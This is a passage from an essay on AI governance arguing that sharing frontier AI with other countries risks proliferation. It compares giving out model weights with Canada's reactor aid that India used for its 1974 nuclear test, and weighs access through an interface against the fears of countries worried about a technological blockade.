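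Finally, sharing the benefits of AI can spread its dangers. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Similarly, a country that received a frontier model's weights in return for restraint could break its promise, keep the weights, remove the safeguards and train the model further. Access through a website or programming interface is safer, because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off access. Sharing the medicines that AI helps discover is safer still. But a country that shares Ding's fear of a technological blockade would not be much reassured by a service that a foreign company could switch off, and more dependable forms of sharing would be harder for the supplier to reverse.
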